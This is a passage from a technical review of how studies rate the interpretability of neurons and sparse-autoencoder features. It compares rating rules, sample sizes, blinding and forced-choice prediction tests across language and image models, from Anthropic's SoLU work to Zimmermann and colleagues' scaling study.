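In the larger models, many early neurons combined tokens into meaningful units. One fired on "ing" when it completed the word "Trending". Three others fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not in English. Neurons near the output often did the reverse. One fired on the token "n" and raised the probability of "app", which helps the model write "nappies". The middle layers had more abstract neurons, such as one that appeared to fire on numbers only when they counted people.

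A quick rating probably works better for some of these neurons than for others. A rater could see at a glance that a neuron fires on the "ing" in "Trending". With the people-counting neuron, a rater would immediately notice that numbers were highlighted, but might need longer to see that they all counted people. Under the 80% rule, the rater could correctly judge this neuron interpretable while describing it too broadly, as a neuron for numbers.

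The team also saw that neurons seemed to split into more specific ones as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with sixteen digits, 0–9 and a–f), while a larger one had separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. Someone naming these neurons has to notice both the character and its context.

### The weak result at 64 layers

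The evidence that SoLU's benefit drops in larger models is weaker than Elhage and colleagues suggest when they describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters. The gap between SoLU and ordinary models falls from 25 points in smaller models to 9 at 64 layers, a difference of 16 points with a standard error of almost 10. The 95% interval for the gap at 64 layers runs from −8 to 26, which includes both zero and the 25 points found in smaller models.

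Raters passed about 60% of 240 neurons in the smaller SoLU models but 42% of 60 in the largest. The difference of 18 points is about two and a half times its standard error. This is fairly good evidence that raters passed a smaller share of neurons in the largest SoLU model, but the evidence is weaker that SoLU's advantage over the ordinary design shrank. There was also only one SoLU model of that size.

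If the drop is real, one explanation the team offers is that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters need more than a minute or two to identify. The team's informal impression was that concepts in the 64-layer model were more sophisticated.

If neurons get harder to recognise as models grow, the share of neurons that pass should also fall in the ordinary 64-layer model, but it was 33%, about the same as in the smaller ordinary models. The explanation could still hold if the neurons that pass in ordinary models are mostly simple ones, such as detectors for single words, which occur at every size, while the additional ones in SoLU models are more abstract. The percentages don't show whether this is true.

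Alternatively, the team suggests that something about deep models or the way they train weakens SoLU's usual effect. The larger models ran differently in at least one known way. Their MLP layers were too big for a single chip, so the team split each layer across several and applied the softmax and layer norm separately to each part. A neuron then competed only with others in its part. Informal experiments suggested that this had little effect on interpretability.

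Having raters re-examine each SoLU neuron they rejected in the 24-layer and 64-layer models, for ten minutes per neuron, would help distinguish between the explanations. If sophisticated concepts caused the drop, raters should reclassify more neurons as interpretable in the larger model, mostly in its middle layers. The original sample can't show which layers the drop occurred in, because 60 neurons from 64 layers is less than one per layer.

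If SoLU works less well in deep models, extra time should help about equally at both sizes. The strongest neurons in each layer might also account for less of that layer's total activation. Training a model with 50 billion parameters but fewer, wider layers would show whether depth or size was responsible.

Chance is the easiest explanation to test, since that only requires rating more neurons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 450 neurons from each model. Rating all of them at the original pace would take 15 to 30 hours.

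### Could the raters tell the models apart?

Although each neuron's origin was hidden, the raters might have been able to guess it from the neuron's appearance, because they saw activations as shades of red and SoLU changes the contrast between strong and weak activations.

Suppose a neuron in a large layer receives an input of 4 at one token and 1 at another, while the layer's other neurons receive the same inputs both times. GeLU produces activations of about 4.0 and 0.8, so the first is almost five times the second. With SoLU, the first is about 80 times the second, because SoLU's exponential amplifies the difference. If colour depth is proportional to activation, the second token is about a fifth as dark as the first under GeLU and just over 1% as dark under SoLU. A passage from an ordinary model might therefore be covered in faint pink, while one from a SoLU model might have a few dark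 words on a white background.

A rater who had spent time with both kinds of model could learn to recognise this. Elhage had trained the SoLU models and built the software for exploring neurons. The commentary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes a companion video in which a speaker says everyone on the team found the neurons "night and day different to look at". The speaker may have meant that the neurons were easier to understand, not that their highlights looked different. Either way, someone with that impression would have a good chance of guessing which kind of model a very clean or very messy neuron came from.

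The result at 64 layers is some evidence against a large bias. If raters recognised SoLU neurons and favoured them, they should have done so at that size too, but the gap was only 9 points. That figure is imprecise, so it limits the possible size of the bias only loosely.

The contrast could also affect the ratings of someone who didn't know which model was which. Stray firings that would be visible under GeLU nearly disappear under SoLU, so the neuron looks cleaner. Blinding can't correct for this, because the activations shown to the rater are themselves different. The instructions reduce the problem by asking only about the strongest firings. But the stricter rater, who seemed less willing to ignore small activations, also found the largest gap between the designs, as one would expect if faint highlights counted against the ordinary models.

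SoLU can change which passages become a neuron's top examples. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 4 in one passage, where three other neurons receive 0, and 5 in a second passage, where one of the others receives 6 and the rest 0. Under GeLU, the second passage ranks higher. Under SoLU, the first ranks higher, because the neuron's activations are about 3.8 and 1.3. SoLU therefore favours passages in which the other neurons receive much smaller inputs, and these may well be the ones with the clearest theme.

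This reordering depends partly on how the activation function is written, which can change without affecting the model's output. The layer norm cancels any factor that scales the whole list of activations, including the sum in the softmax's denominator, so LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)), where LN is the layer norm. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model trained with x · exp(x) as its activation function would behave identically. Its activations before the layer norm would be different, though. In the example, they would be about 218 and 742, so the second passage would again rank first. Raters could thus see different top examples, and perhaps give different verdicts, for two models that always produce the same output.

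A repeat of the experiment could fix some of these problems with little extra work. Raters could guess each neuron's origin after giving their verdict, and if they guessed no better than chance, the blinding worked. The software could also colour tokens by rank instead of by activation, so both designs would have the same mix of dark and faint highlights.

### Features that the raters could not see

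The raters judged activations before the layer norm, but the rest of the network receives the values after it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU models have two kinds of features. Some are represented by single neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons, and SoLU makes them so small that they have a large effect only when the first kind is absent and the layer norm scales them up.

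The team looked for the second tier by comparing dataset examples from different parts of the activation range, before and after the layer norm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples failed to fit the apparent meaning after the layer norm, especially at weak activations. One author then sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. Unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after the layer norm than before it. He wasn't blinded, and the team call the exercise informal, but they believe the effect is real because it was so striking.

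The 60% figure is therefore compatible with a model that still has a lot of superposition. A SoLU neuron can pass the test because it has a clear meaning when it fires strongly, and still carry part of many fainter features that the raters could not see. Elhage and colleagues warn that those features may be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that anyone who looked only at SoLU's output could wrongly believe they had understood everything. They still thought the change was worthwhile because it let them understand many more features. They have since become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples, particularly as a guide for designing new architectures.

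The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU models as uncommon. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in 2023 that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic.

Other researchers have continued to design networks for interpretability by restricting the weights instead of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents the layer norm problem as a reason to constrain the whole network and not just one step. In the method it describes, training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, in some cases leaving fewer than 1%. The neurons become more monosemantic, and each has far fewer connections to trace. However, unlike SoLU networks with layer norm, these networks perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size and take much more computing power to train.

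## The rule for a "yes": thresholds, several patterns and graded scores

Anthropic's raters counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. Other researchers have used a different threshold, allowed a neuron to have several patterns, or given a graded score instead of a yes or no. The fractions they report for neurons in ordinary networks range from 28% to 100%. The networks also differ, but changing the rule alone can turn a "yes" into a "no" for the same neuron.

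### Marking the examples that don't fit

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two image networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and the other into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The researchers wanted to know whether the scene network had learned to detect objects without object labels.

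The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each neuron, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, each cut down to the region where the neuron fired. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores for the neuron. Workers could submit their answers only after marking all three as misfits.

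The share of images that fit the theme is the neuron's precision. In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a precision above 75%, which means that at least 46 of their 60 images fit. Zhou and colleagues used this cut-off to choose which neurons to include when they compared the themes in different layers. They didn't present the 60% as the share of interpretable neurons. Because they had a precision for every neuron, they could have switched to an 80% threshold without new ratings from the workers. This isn't possible with Anthropic's verdicts, because a "yes" could mean that 80% of the firings fit or that all of them did.

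Precision depends on how broad a name the worker chooses. Suppose 40 of a neuron's 60 images show dogs, 15 show cats and 5 show cars. The neuron's precision is 67% if the worker writes "dog" and 92% if the worker writes "animal". Neither this rule nor Anthropic's penalises the broader name.

Both rules also give every example the same weight. *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing* criticises Anthropic's rule for not rigorously accounting for the size of the activations. A neuron can pass even if its two or three strongest activations don't fit the pattern, and those may affect the network's output most.

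The result also depends on which kinds of theme count. Zhou and colleagues accepted answers such as "blue" or "vertical lines", which would have counted as a "no" in the volunteer experiment by Gale and colleagues.

### Letting a neuron have several patterns

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found a pattern in every neuron they examined. They studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. (They call a neuron's incoming weights its "key".)

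The model processes text from left to right, so the researchers measured each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. For example, the prefixes of "The cat slept" are "The", "The cat" and "The cat slept". For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes that activated it most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student described each pattern and classified it as shallow, such as a recurring word, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. A prefix could belong to more than one pattern.

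The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes belonged to at least one. The reported fraction of 100% is much less surprising given that a pattern needed only three of the 25 prefixes, or 12%. A neuron whose top prefixes covered seven unrelated topics, with three prefixes each, would have seven patterns and 84% coverage, but Anthropic's raters would have rejected it.

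Many of the real neurons may have been mixtures of this kind. The average of 3.6 patterns doesn't show how many neurons were polysemantic, because patterns overlapped and two of them can describe the same thing. For example, one neuron in the sixth layer fired on prefixes about the military that ended in "base" or "bases", which is both a shallow and a semantic pattern. If patterns never overlapped, an average of 3.6 would mean that each covered only about five of the 25 prefixes.

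Geva and colleagues print all 25 prefixes for one neuron, so readers can apply other rules to it. Twenty-one end in the word "press". Four are about the press or news, and three of those also end in "press". The "press" pattern alone covers 84% of the prefixes, so the neuron would also pass thresholds of 75% and 80%. Three prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of them end in "switched", one fewer than a third pattern would need.

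Even this neuron does not clearly respond to one kind of thing, because the word it responds to has several meanings. In some of the prefixes "press" means pushing a button, in others it means journalists, and in one it is a wrestling move. A rater who accepts a word as a pattern would call the neuron monosemantic, but one who looks for a shared meaning might not.

Shallow patterns dominated the lower nine layers, and semantic patterns were more common in the upper layers. A test that used no raters supports this. When the researchers removed the last word or word piece from the top examples of 1,600 neurons, activations changed less in the upper layers, as we would expect if those neurons depend less on a particular final word. A study that counted only semantic patterns would therefore find fewer interpretable neurons in the lower layers.

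### Deciding which patterns count

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) separated word patterns from broader concepts. They examined one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One author looked at the ten texts that activated each neuron most strongly and labelled the neuron superficial, conceptual or uninterpretable. Superficial neurons respond to things like the word "the", punctuation or digits, while conceptual neurons respond to a topic or sentiment that spans several words.

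The rater also judged features from a sparse autoencoder and from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer's whole computation using a few active features at a time. Another sample came from the layer's own neurons, with all but the ten strongest set to zero at each token. The rater saw 50 items of each kind in random order, without being told where each came from.

| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Any pattern | Conceptual only |
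|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 28% | 16% |
| Neurons, ten strongest only | 9 | 9 | 32 | 36% | 18% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30% | 18% |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 | 54% | 22% |

The transcoder's lead over the neurons depends on the rule for a "yes". If superficial patterns count, the lead is 26 percentage points, 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. If only concepts count, it is 6 points, less than its standard error.

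The 28% for neurons is far below the 100% that Geva and colleagues reported, although both studies looked at a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary transformers. The models differ, but the different rules for a "yes" probably explain much of the gap. If three of a neuron's examples share a topic and the rest are unrelated, the neuron has a pattern under the 2020 rule, but a rater looking for a clear overall pattern would probably call it uninterpretable.

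Ye and colleagues also tested whether a person could guess where each item came from. An annotator studied some examples labeled with their sources, then chose among the four sources for each item. The annotator identified 86% of the ordinary neurons but only 13% to 28% of the items from each of the other sources, where random guessing would give 25%. The annotator had noticed that ordinary neurons tended to have small activations that varied a lot. A similar clue might have let raters recognize the SoLU neurons in Anthropic's study.

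### Yes, maybe and no

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) gave raters a middle option. Their raters judged features instead of neurons because the study compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The standard design tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present, because its training penalises large activations. The gated design decides whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first decision.

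Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came from several layers and were taken from MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. For each feature, the rater looked for an explanation of its behaviour, especially its strongest activations, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

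Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared features in pairs that shared a rater, model, site and layer, so a strict rater or a difficult layer would affect both designs equally. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. The gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. The researchers concluded that the gated features were at least comparably interpretable, but couldn't say for certain that the gated features were better.

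The advantage was largest for MLP outputs, at 0.40 (interval 0.18 to 0.63), and close to zero at the other two sites. Testing three sites makes a chance finding more likely, but the p-value for MLP outputs was 0.003, which would still be significant after correcting for three tests.

An average difference of 0.13 can correspond to different changes in the share of interpretable features. If 13 in every 100 features moved from "maybe" to "yes", the average would rise by 0.13 and the share of "yes" answers by 13 percentage points. If they moved from "no" to "maybe" instead, the average would rise by the same amount, but the share of "yes" answers wouldn't change. Whether a study reports any improvement can therefore depend on whether it counts "maybe" as interpretable.

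Raters were not supposed to know a feature's site, but this blinding partly failed. Because of a debugging problem, they judged Gemma's attention features separately and so knew where these came from. The sites contributed equal numbers of features, so this affects 64 of the 192 Gemma features. It probably did little harm to the main comparison, because both features in a pair came from the same site and the raters still didn't know which design was which. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between sites, since a rater who expected attention features to be obscure might have given up on them sooner.

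### Agreeing with a name that a program chose

In all these studies, the raters looked for a pattern themselves. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, instead showed raters a name for the neuron and asked whether it fit. The names came from CLIP-Dissect, a program for naming neurons in image networks. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to choose from a list of 20,000 common English words the one that best matches a neuron's activations.

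In the crowd study, workers saw a neuron's top ten images alongside the program's word for it, and rated how much they agreed with the word from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The study covered five layers in each of two networks, with up to 200 neurons per layer and three raters per neuron. The average rating was 3.57. Layer averages ranged from 3.33 to 3.90 and were highest in the first layer tested.

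For comparison, Oikarinen and Weng gave ten neurons per layer a random word from the list. These words averaged 2.61, well above the lowest possible rating. The program's words averaged 3.57, about 40% of the way from 2.61 to a perfect 5. Without the random words for comparison, a reader might overestimate how much better 3.57 is than the rating of a worthless answer.

A low rating can mean that the neuron has no clear pattern or that the program chose a poor word. For one neuron, CLIP-Dissect chose "zebra", although Oikarinen and Weng think the neuron probably detects stripes. A rater who disagreed with "zebra" would lower the average, but they might have written "stripes" if asked for a name. A suggested word can also make a weak pattern look convincing and so raise the rating. The average therefore can't be converted into the share of neurons that people could name.

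High ratings are also limited evidence because, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations of this kind check only whether a description matches a neuron's top activations.

In an earlier test with more explicit rules, two evaluators judged the program's names for 500 neurons. "Yes" meant that the name described most of the ten images well. "Maybe" meant that it fit about half of them (three to six), or was slightly wrong or too generic. With "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as a good match for 65.5% of neurons on average, but 31% "yes" and 69% "maybe" would give the same score as 65.5% "yes" and no "maybe".

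They also used these ratings to estimate the share of interpretable neurons. The program gives each name a similarity score. They picked the lowest cut-off at which the neurons above it had an average rating of at least 0.75, and counted those neurons as interpretable. This gave 69.7% of the neurons in one network and 77.8% in the other. A higher target than 0.75 would have produced lower percentages. Neurons below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, so many must have had names that fit at least partly.

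### Scores across the activation range

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues changed both the examples and the rubric. They thought earlier work, including Anthropic's own, had focused too much on the strongest firings. They compared the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on those neurons' activations.

*Towards Monosemanticity* divided each neuron's or feature's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly from them. The rater, Adam Jermyn, formed one overall interpretation of each neuron or feature and then scored intervals separately against it. He was one of the paper's authors and had helped to write the rubric, but he didn't know whether he was looking at a neuron or a feature. The work was slow, so he scored only 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, or about two and a half each.

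The rubric also covered whether the next tokens that a neuron or feature promotes fit the interpretation. A neuron for DNA sequences, for example, should promote strings of the letters A, C, G and T.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. Form an interpretation from all the intervals and the promoted tokens | none |
| 2. Rate your confidence in it | 0–3 |
| 3. Rate how well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
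| 4. Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| 5. If some promoted tokens don't fit, check whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| 6. Rate how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, although the points for the steps add up to 15, because the point in step 5 is available only if some promoted tokens don't fit, and then step 4 can't receive full marks.

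The median neuron scored 0, and the median feature interval scored 12. Intervals with stronger activations were more consistent with the interpretations. The team left out features that never fired in a large sample of text, and 292 that fired extremely rarely. Almost none of those 292 seem to be interpretable, but including them would hardly have moved the median, because they make up only 7% of the features that fired.

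A score of 0 usually means that the rater couldn't form an interpretation, not that he found one and every example contradicted it. Without an interpretation, he can't rate his confidence in it, compare it with the tokens or judge how specific it is, so every step after the first also gives 0. A neuron that responds clearly to four unrelated topics could therefore score the same as one that fires at random. A weak interpretation still earns a few points, so the scale has a gap just above 0.

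The medians also don't show what fraction of neurons or features were interpretable. If 65% of the neurons scored 0 and the other 35% scored 14, the median would be 0. A median of 0 for neurons is therefore compatible with the 35% that Anthropic's raters had passed in ordinary models the year before, with the 28% that Ye and colleagues found later, and with no interpretable neurons. The median of 12 for features means that at least half of the intervals scored 12 or more. The team considered features quite interpretable above a score of 8, a threshold they called very subjective, and the share of intervals above it could be anything from half to all.

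The real disagreement with Ye and colleagues is about the features of sparse autoencoders. Their rater found no clear pattern in 35 of 50 features, and if each of those scored 0 on the 2023 rubric, the median feature would score 0 too. This could be because Gemma is a much larger model, because its autoencoder learned from the layer's output instead of the neurons inside it, or because the rater saw ten top texts without any promoted tokens. Each study also relied on one rater, whose standards may have been unusual. Features could still be more interpretable than neurons in Gemma as well, since the sample was small. They passed 2 percentage points more often than neurons, with a 95% interval from −16 to 20.

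Blinding may also have been imperfect in the 2023 study, because raters could have recognised autoencoder features by how few tokens they fire on. Still, the gap between medians of 0 and 12 is large, and Anthropic's Claude model was also better at explaining and predicting the features' activations than the neurons'.

Adding the points together makes the scores harder to interpret. An interval that gets full marks for confidence, fit and specificity but nothing for the promoted tokens still scores 11, well above 8, even though half of the evidence about what the neuron does counts against the interpretation. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers often mix criteria that provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic with criteria that describe how easily people can understand it. The paper says a monosemantic unit must correspond to a single variable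 that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and breaking it down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, a rater's confidence does not help make a neuron monosemantic, though the rubric gives up to three points for it.

### One neuron under every rule

Suppose that, of the 20 text snippets that most strongly activate a neuron in a language model, 17 are about music and 3 are about law. The neuron also fires more weakly on all kinds of text. The table applies each rule to this neuron, using snippets in place of images where the study used images. The points on the 2023 rubric are illustrative.

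| Rule | What the rater records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at least 80% of the strongest firings | "Music" explains 17 of 20, or 85% | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, precision above 75% | "Music", with three misfits | Passes at 85% |
| Geva and colleagues, at least three examples per pattern | "Music" and "law" | Two patterns, full coverage |
| Ye and colleagues, superficial, conceptual or uninterpretable | A topic in most of the top ten | Conceptual |
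| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, yes, maybe or no | "Music", with some doubt about the law snippets | 2 or 1 |
| Oikarinen and Weng, with the name "music" | At least seven of the top ten fit | Yes |
| Oikarinen and Weng, with the name "law" | At most three of the top ten fit | No or maybe |
| Bricken and colleagues, strongest interval | "Music" fits most examples | 10 of 14 |
| Bricken and colleagues, a weak interval | "Music" fits few examples | 7 of 14 |

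On the 2023 rubric, the rater gives 1 point for confidence, because the weaker firings are so mixed, and 2 for specificity, because music is a fairly broad topic. If most of the promoted tokens are musical terms, that earns 2 points, and if their effects are clearly larger than the rest, that earns 1 more. The neuron then has 6 points before the rater considers the examples in a particular interval. The strongest interval earns 4 more for fit, for a total of 10, and a weak one earns 1, for a total of 7. If the mixed firings had kept the rater from settling on "music", both intervals would score 0.

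The neuron isn't strictly monosemantic, since it responds to law as well as music. It still passes the rules that use only top examples, because law is rare among those examples and the other text doesn't appear in them.

Small changes to the top 20 snippets affect the rules' verdicts differently. With 16 snippets about music and 4 about law, the neuron still passes at both 80% and 75%. With 15 and 5, it fails both, because Zhou and colleagues required a precision above 75%. If one of the original three law snippets were about cooking instead, law would no longer count as a pattern for Geva and colleagues, and coverage would drop to 85%. The verdicts would also change if a rater noticed that the law snippets were all about copyright in songs, because "music" would then cover all 20.

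Studies can disagree most when a neuron's snippets are split evenly between patterns. If ten snippets are about music and ten are about law, the two patterns together cover all twenty, but each covers only 50%, well short of 80%. If every neuron in a network were like this, one study could report that 100% of them had recognisable patterns and another that none were interpretable, even if neither rater made a mistake.

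## The examples shown: how many, and from which part of the activation range

A rater applies a rule to a handful of examples, and a different handful from the same neuron could lead to a different verdict. Suppose that 70% of a neuron's strong activations come from one concept and the rest from various others. This neuron should fail Anthropic's 80% rule, but a rater who sees only five examples will pass it slightly more than half the time.

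### Passing by luck

Treat each example as an independent draw that shows the concept with probability 0.7. With five examples, the neuron passes if at least four of them show the concept. The chance that all five do is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 0.360, because any of the five could be the exception. Together that makes 0.53. For n examples and a concept with share p, the chance of passing is

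P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every whole number k from 80% of n to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n examples show the concept. The table gives the result for this neuron and two others.

| Examples | Needed to pass | One concept at 70% | One concept at 90% | Two concepts at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
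| 20 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The last column is for a neuron that responds equally often to two things, such as cats and cars. It can pass as either a cat neuron or a car neuron, which doubles its chances. With five examples, more than a third of such neurons would appear to have a single meaning.

If every neuron in a network were like the one at 70%, none would meet the rule, but a study would report that 53%, 38% or 24% of them were interpretable, depending on how many examples it used. Getting the figure below 2% takes about 100 examples per neuron. Small samples also hide differences between models. If one model's neurons are all at 70% and another's at 90%, the reported fractions differ by 72 percentage points with 20 examples but only 39 with five.

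Rounding matters too. With six examples, 80% means five out of six, and the neuron at 70% passes with probability 0.42 instead of 0.53.

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the strong firings, but top examples come from the very top of the range. A rater who sees the top five instead of the top 20 sees fewer examples and also stronger ones. If a neuron's firings fit a single pattern more consistently as they get stronger, as seems to happen for many neurons, five examples will make it look even more interpretable than the table suggests. Repetition in the dataset can also make a neuron look more interpretable, since 20 snippets copied from the same few web pages provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

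### Predicting instead of judging

A forced-choice test doesn't need a rule for what counts as a "yes". The rater looks at reference images that illustrate a neuron's behaviour, then picks which of two new images they think activates the neuron more. They don't have to name what the neuron responds to. Only one choice is correct, so a rater who guesses will be right half the time on average.

In the first experiment of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had ten people who knew about image networks judge 45 neurons from nine parts of InceptionV1, starting at mixed3a. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in the image. When there were reference images, one side of the screen showed nine that activated the neuron very strongly, and the other showed nine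 that activated it very weakly. These were photographs or synthesized images, depending on the condition, and one condition had no reference images. The two test images in the middle were always photographs.

Raters chose correctly 82% (±4) of the time with synthesized reference images and 92% (±2) of the time with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without reference images they were close to chance, so they weren't succeeding just by picking the more striking photograph. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that raters did better with them.

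Guessing alone would give a score of 50%, so these scores are higher than the share of cases in which raters knew the answer. If a rater knows the answer in a share k of the cases and guesses in the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. By this estimate, raters knew the answer in 64% of cases with synthesized images and 84% with photographs. The estimate is rough because raters sometimes have a hunch rather than knowing the answer or guessing blindly.

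The synthesized images activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, beyond the range that photographs reach. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the synthesis once the images activated the neurons as strongly as the photographs did, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Photographs were more useful than synthesized images for predicting how a neuron responds to other photographs.

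Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best performance they could. The strongly activating test image ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 photographs, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. The 92% is therefore close to an upper limit on how well people can predict these neurons' responses from such examples. The researchers warn that the results might not hold for test images with less extreme activations.

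### One reference image or nine

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, compared four ways of presenting the reference images. Raters saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthesized images |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |

Extra images of either kind tended to help, and photographs helped more. The 18-point rise for photographs combines two changes, so it can't all be attributed to either the larger number of strong images or the addition of weak ones. After correcting for guessing, the share of cases in which the rater knew the answer rose from 46% to 82%, although the neurons themselves were no easier to understand in one condition than in the other.

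Raters can also use the weakly activating images to find the answer. If they recognise which test image belongs with the weak ones, the other must be correct, even if they have no idea what activates the neuron. Several people told the researchers that comparing strong and weak images had been important. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before ReLU, so the weak images are the ones that push the neuron furthest below zero. These images can share a theme, which makes them more informative than images that simply do not activate the neuron. For one easy kind of neuron, one set showed dogs and the other showed humans, so a rater could get every question right by looking for humans.

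Both experiments used the same arrangement of nine strong and nine weak images, but the score for synthesized images fell from 82% in the first to 72% in the second. The score for photographs barely changed. The two experiments used different people and mostly different neurons. The difference in people is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because experts and lay participants did about equally well in the second experiment. Comparing scores from different studies is risky when the same team's results can differ by ten points between experiments.

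Some neurons were easy to predict from photographs but hard to predict from synthesized images, or the reverse. For a neuron in layer 4d, nine of ten raters chose correctly with photographs, but only four did with synthesized images. A neuron in layer 5b showed the opposite pattern. These figures are noisy because each condition had only ten answers, but they suggest that a study could classify the same neuron as clear or obscure depending on which kind of image it showed raters.

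### Nine networks at about 80%

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same test to compare nine image networks. Larger networks could be expected to do better because having more neurons reduces the need for features to share them, and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like those of people.

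As in the earlier study, participants saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had trained on about a million images, but two had trained on 400 million. The researchers tested 767 neurons, with 84 from each network in the main comparison, and about 30 people judged each neuron. They recruited over 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks for attention and repeat participation.

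With photographs as reference images, the score was about 80% for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. Scores were again higher with photographs than with synthesized images in all seven networks where the researchers tried both.

The sample could reliably detect differences of about ten points, which Zimmermann and colleagues considered large enough to matter in practice. Smaller effects of scale could have gone unnoticed. The networks also differed in design, so a benefit from size could in principle have offset a harm from the newer designs. But the results clearly conflict with the hope that individual neurons would be much easier to understand in bigger networks without anyone trying to make them so.

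The researchers picked a layer at random and then a neuron within it, so each layer counts equally towards a network's score, however many neurons it has. Networks of this kind usually have more neurons in their later layers. Weighting the layers equally probably makes little difference for most of the nine networks, because their early and late layers had similar scores. In the version of ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images, however, later layers tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), so an average over all its neurons would probably be higher than the one in the study.

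Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every neuron in GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. They count roughly 7,000 neurons, so the cost is about $3.60 per neuron. Their count is lower than Distill's 10,000, presumably because they left out some layers. At the pace of Anthropic's raters, one person could give each of the 7,000 neurons a single verdict in 120 to 230 hours, but nobody could check whether the verdicts were right. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel avoided the cost in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* by replacing the raters with a program.

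### Test images from further down the range

In the main comparison, as in the earlier study, the test images came from the extremes of the activation range. Out of about a million images, the reference images came from the 180 or so that activated a neuron most strongly, and the strong test image came from the next 20. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on more data, using less extreme test images but the same reference images.

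| Difficulty | Strong test image | Approximate rank among a million images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Near the maximum | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000 |

The weak test images also came from closer to the middle of the activation range as the task got harder. Even the hardest pairs were still far apart, with one image near the 85th percentile and the other near the 15th.

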